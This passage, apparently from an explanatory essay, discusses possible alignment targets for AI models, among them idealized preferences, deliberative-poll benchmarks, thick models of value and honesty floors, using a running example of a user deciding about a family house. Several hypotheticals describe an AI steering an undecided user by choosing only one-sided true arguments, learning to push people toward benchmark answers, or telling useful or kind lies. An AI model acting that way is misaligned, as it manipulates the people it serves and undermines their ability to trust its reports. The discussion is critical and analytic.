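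These results are encouraging about average opinion, but they don't show that any particular participant reached the view they would have reached in a deliberative poll. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that experts have to choose the briefing material for the polls, and that nobody can make that choice from a "view from nowhere". They don't recommend the benchmark as a training target. A model trained to match the polls might learn to push people towards the recorded answers without giving them better reasons.

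An assistant that selects the arguments can also select the conclusion, at least for someone who starts out undecided and hears from nobody else. Suppose there are ten true and relevant points about Ana's house, five for keeping it and five for selling it. Each would move her one unit in its direction, she starts at zero, and the conversation has room for four. The AI can leave her at +4 by choosing only points for keeping the house, or at −4 by choosing only points for selling it, even though it never lies to her and she weighs every point for herself. Ana is better protected if she already knows most of the points, or if her brother supplies the ones that the AI left out.

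Asking a second AI may not help much. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models' effects on people's views, and they cite research showing that different models tend to share the same political biases. They also note that their models changed people's views less than models instructed to persuade did in earlier research. A developer's instructions may therefore matter more than which model Ana uses.

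*Constructive Alignment* proposes explicit limits on how an AI may change its users. One of them concerns conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as short-term wants and long-term commitments:

Σ γᵗ D(t) ≤ ε,

where D(t) is the amount of conflict at time t, γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the most that the designers will tolerate. This could stop an AI from leaving Ana permanently at odds with herself. But honest advice can also cause conflict, for example if she learns that she can't keep the house and retire early. With a very small ε, the AI might have to withhold that. To set ε, designers must decide how much discomfort is worth causing for the sake of better reflection.

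### Aiming at something other than preferences

Some writers on alignment would stop treating preferences, idealized or not, as the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should meet standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what someone wants or pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer, and who helps people make informed decisions without trying to optimize their lives. They also argue that developers already do something like this. When people rate a model's answers during training, they usually judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally want them.

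A good assistant could explain the couple's offer, tell Ana how the two months might affect her, ask for more time and leave the decision to her, all without knowing which month reveals what she wants. This seems right in many ordinary cases, but in some harder ones the assistant still has to judge which choices reflect what a person really wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that if someone wants to cause harm out of anger, a good assistant might dissuade them from acting against their "better nature". If Ana decides to sell the house the day after an argument with her brother, the assistant needs some view of whether that decision reflects her better nature.

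Edelman and colleagues propose richer models of what people value, called thick models of value. A preference ranking may record that someone scrolls through social media every evening, but not whether they do it out of friendship, habit or addiction. The ranking also doesn't specify what counts as full information or as a distorting condition. Edelman and colleagues would build some of those judgments into the model openly. A thick model would restrict what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, but would leave open which values people should hold.

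One early implementation, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, so that they describe things like kindness or support instead of giving a political slogan. A similar interview with Ana might reveal that she cares about having somewhere for the whole family to meet. She could then consider options the table left out, such as selling the house and renting a larger one every summer.

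This could be more useful than a more precise forecast, but Edelman and colleagues say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. *Constructive Alignment* argues that their proposal describes what coherent values would look like without explaining how to train a system to preserve them. Designers would also have to defend their theory of what counts as a value. Ana may disagree, for example, if the interview discards her wish to impress her neighbours on the grounds that it isn't a real value.

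Kazeev and Phan would instead set minimum standards that no preference can override. In their view, an AI should be as competent as possible while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. They argue that these standards can be tested without relying on people's approval. For example, forecasting scores can test accuracy, and researchers can check whether an AI expresses more confidence than it has. As long as an AI meets these standards, they accept many different trade-offs between values.

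Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a constraint because an AI judged only on competence could be rewarded for useful lies. If it aims only at good outcomes, it might learn to exaggerate a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. In Ana's case, the floor would forbid the AI from inventing a leak in the roof to talk her out of keeping the house, or from helping her hide a real leak from a buyer. It wouldn't determine whether she should sell. Even competence depends on what she is trying to achieve, and they leave contested goals to the band of legitimate trade-offs above the floor.

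Critics could object that the floor reflects one culture's ideals. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of it comes from within some tradition, but reply that accuracy can be checked against reality, whereas attitudes to gender roles, for instance, cannot. This difference explains why accuracy is easier to measure than those attitudes, but doesn't establish that designers should make it compulsory. That is a further normative claim, though few people would reject it.

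Idealized preferences may still help explain why such standards are worth having. Kazeev and Phan say the floor captures what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to deal with, even though people often reward flattery in the moment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that if everyone understood the costs and benefits, they might on reflection prefer to let copyright holders veto the use of their work. In both cases, reflection supports a general rule, and the AI doesn't have to work out what each user would want on reflection before it acts.

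This role is much less demanding. Ana's preferences about the house may depend on where she spends the month, but either way she would probably want an assistant that tells her the truth about the roof. Researchers could test whether people agree on such rules by having them reflect in different ways and comparing their answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider another possible justification besides idealized preferences, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

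Reflection might also support an exception, such as a kind lie, which Kazeev and Phan would still forbid. That may seem odd if reflection is the reason for requiring honesty, but Ana could have a good reason to want the rule without exceptions. If she knew her assistant would lie whenever it predicted that she would approve on reflection, she couldn't rely on what it told her about the roof.
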